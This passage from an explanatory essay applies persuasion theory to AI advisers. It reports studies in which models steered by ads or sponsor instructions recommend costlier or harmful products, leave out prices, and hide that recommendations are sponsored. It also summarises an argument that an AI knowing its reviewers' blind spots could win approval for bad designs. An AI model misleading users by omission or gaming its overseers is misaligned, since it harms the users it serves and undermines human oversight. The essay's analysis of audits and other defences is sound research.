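|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.6 percent | 71.9 percent | 35.3 (23.7 to 46.7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.6 percent | 60.7 percent | 22.2 (11.8 to 33.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 percent | 51.1 percent | 16.6 (6.8 to 27.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8 percent | 43.3 percent | 8.5 (1.2 to 17.7) |
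| GPT-5.2 | 34.2 percent | 37.2 percent | 3.1 (−2.0 to 8.3) |

The researchers also found no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.6, and they can't explain why the models differ. The lead researcher told HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) that he was surprised by how reasonable the answers often looked. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that the models generally resisted ads for clinically inferior products. The ads mostly changed which of several acceptable drugs the models chose. The models mentioned the ad in only about 30 percent of the written answers the researchers examined. The study didn't measure whether anyone's prescription changed.

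An operator can also give a model a purpose through its instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favour sponsoring airlines. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service that would probably harm the user, such as a predatory loan, 71 percent of the time.

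The experimenters supplied the sponsor in both studies, so the results show how models behave when they have one, not that any company has secretly given them one. Users may not notice if a company does. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which most participants described advisers with a hidden aim as helpful.

Some chatbots, like the agreeable one that Chandra and colleagues simulated, mislead people without aiming to get any particular action from them. Theories of interested senders don't describe such chatbots well, and a user who looks for an ulterior motive won't find one.

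### A rule that users can't see

A developer trains a model before anyone asks it a question, and the same model then answers millions of people. In this respect the developer resembles the prosecutor, who chooses his investigation before he knows whether the defendant is guilty. A face-to-face seller, by contrast, can adjust his story to each customer.

Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, finds such commitment a stretch for most conversation between individuals but often reasonable when the sender sets up a lasting institution. His example is general guidance to news outlets about how much criticism of the government to allow. A developer's training and instructions give an AI adviser similar guidance. Little also thinks small breaches don't matter much, as in the case of the prosecutor who sometimes overwrites his reports.

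Unlike the judge, who sees the investigation, a chatbot's user sees only the answers. A developer can change the rule behind them overnight. A new policy on ads would probably make the news, but a change to a model's hidden instructions might not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a last resort in May 2024, less than two years before the company introduced them.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, conclude that cheap talk describes AI advisers better than Bayesian persuasion does, because an adviser replies after seeing the facts and can't commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. They tested eight models in a version of the department head's problem. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, and its goal was for the receiver's guess to exceed that number by a fixed amount, the bias. With a bias of 0.12, in theory a sender can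 credibly reveal only which of two intervals contains the number.

Instead, the models typically announced the true number plus the bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about four and a half times as much information as theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference. When told how many intervals to use, the reasoning models (those that work through a problem before replying) named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model. So these models can be strategically vague, but they were only when the prompt pointed them towards it.

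This result is less reassuring outside the game, because the receiver could undo the exaggeration only by learning how large it was, and someone asking about a drug or a flight usually doesn't know the adviser's bias. A perfectly rational user would allow for every bias the adviser might have and give little weight to advice that suited a sponsor, but a user who wrongly assumed the adviser had no bias could end up worse off for listening. A sender without visible commitment can therefore influence a wary user less than the theory predicts, and a trusting user more.

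Little's doubts about commitment models go beyond AI. He compares five explanations of why anyone listens to a speaker who wants something from them: the message is costly to send, the two sides share an interest, the listener can check the facts, the speaker has a reputation to protect, or the speaker can commit. In his view, the first four give simple insights that researchers can apply to real cases, while commitment models give mostly technical ones. Election campaigns, for example, can't credibly promise not to exaggerate. Commitment is more plausible for partisan media, but models based on reputation make much the same predictions. The most useful lesson of the commitment models is that a favourable message persuades less the more freely the sender uses it, and this also follows from models without commitment.

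He also notes that partisan media seem to move their audience's beliefs on average over long periods, which can't happen under any of the five explanations if the audience is rational. One simple explanation is that viewers don't fully correct for bias. The trials of warnings suggest that people who talk with persuasive chatbots don't fully correct for it either.

These are good reasons not to treat the prosecutor as a model of a chatbot. His 60 percent conviction rate is still useful as a limit on what a sender can get from a rational receiver. An AI adviser that exceeds that limit must be benefiting from its user's mistakes.

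### What the adviser can learn about the user

People tell chatbots a lot about their priors and thresholds. Someone who asks whether to replace her car may mention that she thinks the gearbox is failing and that she would pay up to £1,500 to repair it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes an ad system in which a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers. If the user allows it, the system can also draw on past conversations.

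An AI adviser may learn enough about a user from the current question alone. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI executive, told an advertising conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what the person is trying to do. She was selling a service that doesn't give advertisers detailed profiles, so she had reason to play down their value. But in the trials of persuasive chatbots, prior information about a person also added little.

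Small details in a request can still change what a model recommends. Wu and colleagues added clues about the user's occupation to some flight requests. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64 percent of the richer users and 49 percent of the poorer ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74 and 27 percent. The models may have inferred that richer users would tolerate a higher price, or they may have been reluctant to exploit poorer ones. Either way, users could not have learned of this difference from their own conversations.

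An adviser with a clue to someone's income is still far from knowing her threshold, and Little points out that a sender who doesn't know the prior and threshold fairly well may not gain much from commitment. A chatbot has one advantage over the prosecutor, because it can ask questions before it chooses what to show.

### What else the user can see

An assistant that searches the web reads many pages and reports a few facts from them. In the flight experiments, the models rarely lied about the facts but often left some out. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often than most models, but 98 percent of the time it did not say that a recommendation was sponsored. GPT-5.1 did not say so 89 percent of the time. Some models also hid prices when the comparison would have made the sponsored flight look worse. Receivers in the disclosure experiments often failed to treat that kind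 of omission as bad news.

The user can usually look elsewhere for evidence. Checking a fare on an airline's website takes a minute, though comparing two heart drugs is much harder. The assistant's control over the evidence is also incomplete because other people write the pages it reads, but this doesn't give the user any more control. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

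A user can regain some control over what the adviser tells her by specifying the form of the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) for a comparison table removed the sponsor's advantage in every model. A table with a price column makes it harder to leave the price out, which in the theory's terms reduces the number of signals the sender can choose from. The request didn't help when the sponsored product was harmful, and it requires the user to know which columns to ask for.

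### Advisers that don't model people

If a detailed model of the user makes an adviser dangerous, developers could try to build systems without such a model. The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggested more work in this direction in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were writing about future systems with general, human-level abilities rather than chatbots, and they didn't consider their arguments decisive.

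Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is whether checks on an AI system are independent. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its transport network, and human reviewers judge the result. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to the reviewers is probably good. If it also knows what reviewers like and overlook, a design may look good because the system has fitted it to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

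An AI system that knows its reviewers' blind spots could make their approval much less informative. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, an approved design is then good 82 percent of the time. If the system knew the reviewers' blind spots well enough to get 80 percent of its bad designs approved, the figure would fall to 53 percent, even though the reviewers were just as careful.

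They also argue that a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a bug could turn the first into the second. A bug in a system that knew nothing about people would be less likely to make it manipulative.

The main reply is that useful help requires the same knowledge, and Kumar and Garrabrant list versions of this objection among the difficulties of their own proposal. A system can't easily work out what people want from it without modelling them, and even a transport network is designed for human passengers. A tutor has to know which mistakes a pupil makes, and a manipulator would want to know that too. The seller of a used car can use the buyer's prior, and what she stands to gain or lose, to work out which inspection suits him best. An honest adviser could use the same information to work out how much a perfect inspection is worth to her.

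Garrabrant discussed the proposal to avoid human models with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. The main counterargument in Shah's summary is that avoiding human models rules out having people oversee how a system reasons, since a system under such oversight would probably learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. That oversight might make the system much safer.

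For a general chatbot, the proposal is probably too late as well as too costly, because developers train these models on human-written text and people use them largely because they understand what someone means. The argument about independent checks still gives a reason not to judge an adviser only by whether its users approve of its answers.

### Data limits, second advisers and audits

Limits on personal data reduce what the sender knows, which can help even a perfectly rational receiver, just as the lenient judges gained from the prosecutor's ignorance. OpenAI's limits are partial. Advertisers can't see conversations or memories, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), and users can decline personalised ads. But this keeps information from the advertiser rather than from the system that picks the ad, and that system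 still uses the current topic. When ads launched, the settings page warned users who turned personalisation off that the ads might be less relevant, as Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) shows, but few people would mind that. Restricting the assistant itself would do more harm, since an assistant without a record of a user's allergies would give worse medical advice.

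A second adviser weakens the sender's control over the evidence the user sees. Consulting one takes time and perhaps a paid subscription, and it helps most when the second adviser's interests oppose the first's. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cautions that general conclusions about several senders are delicate, and it studies what a user retains when there is only one misaligned adviser. Two chatbots may share a source of error. Suppose each picks a particular drug 35 percent of the time without an ad and 47.6 percent with one, independently of the other. The chance that both pick it rises from 12 to 23 percent if both have read the ad, and the patient would take their agreement as confirmation. Similarly, a second chatbot that searched the same web pages might recommend the same invented deodorant.

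Audits can help reveal the hidden rule by which a system selects evidence. A fact-checker who read the drug answers one at a time would have found little wrong with them. The researchers found the effect by giving the models the same cases with and without the ad and comparing the totals, and they urge developers to test their own systems this way. To have a four in five chance of detecting a shift from 35 to 47.6 percent, an auditor would need about 240 independent answers with the ad and as many without it. A patient sees only one answer, so she could not detect the shift however careful she was.

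An audit can detect the effect of a factor only if the auditor varies that factor. Wu and colleagues noticed that the system treated rich and poor users differently because they had changed the occupations in the requests. An auditor would therefore need many invented users as well as many questions. She would also have to test the system as the public uses it, with its hidden instructions and ads in place, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model. This would be expensive, and companies would have to give outsiders access they may not want to give.

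Publishing an AI adviser's rule for what it shows users isn't enough to ensure that they benefit from its advice. If everyone can check the rule, the adviser has the same commitment that the prosecutor relies on, and the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's commitment. Publication would protect users who had trusted the adviser too much, but it wouldn't make the adviser tell them more. An auditor would also have to compare the rule with what the same system would show users without a sponsor.
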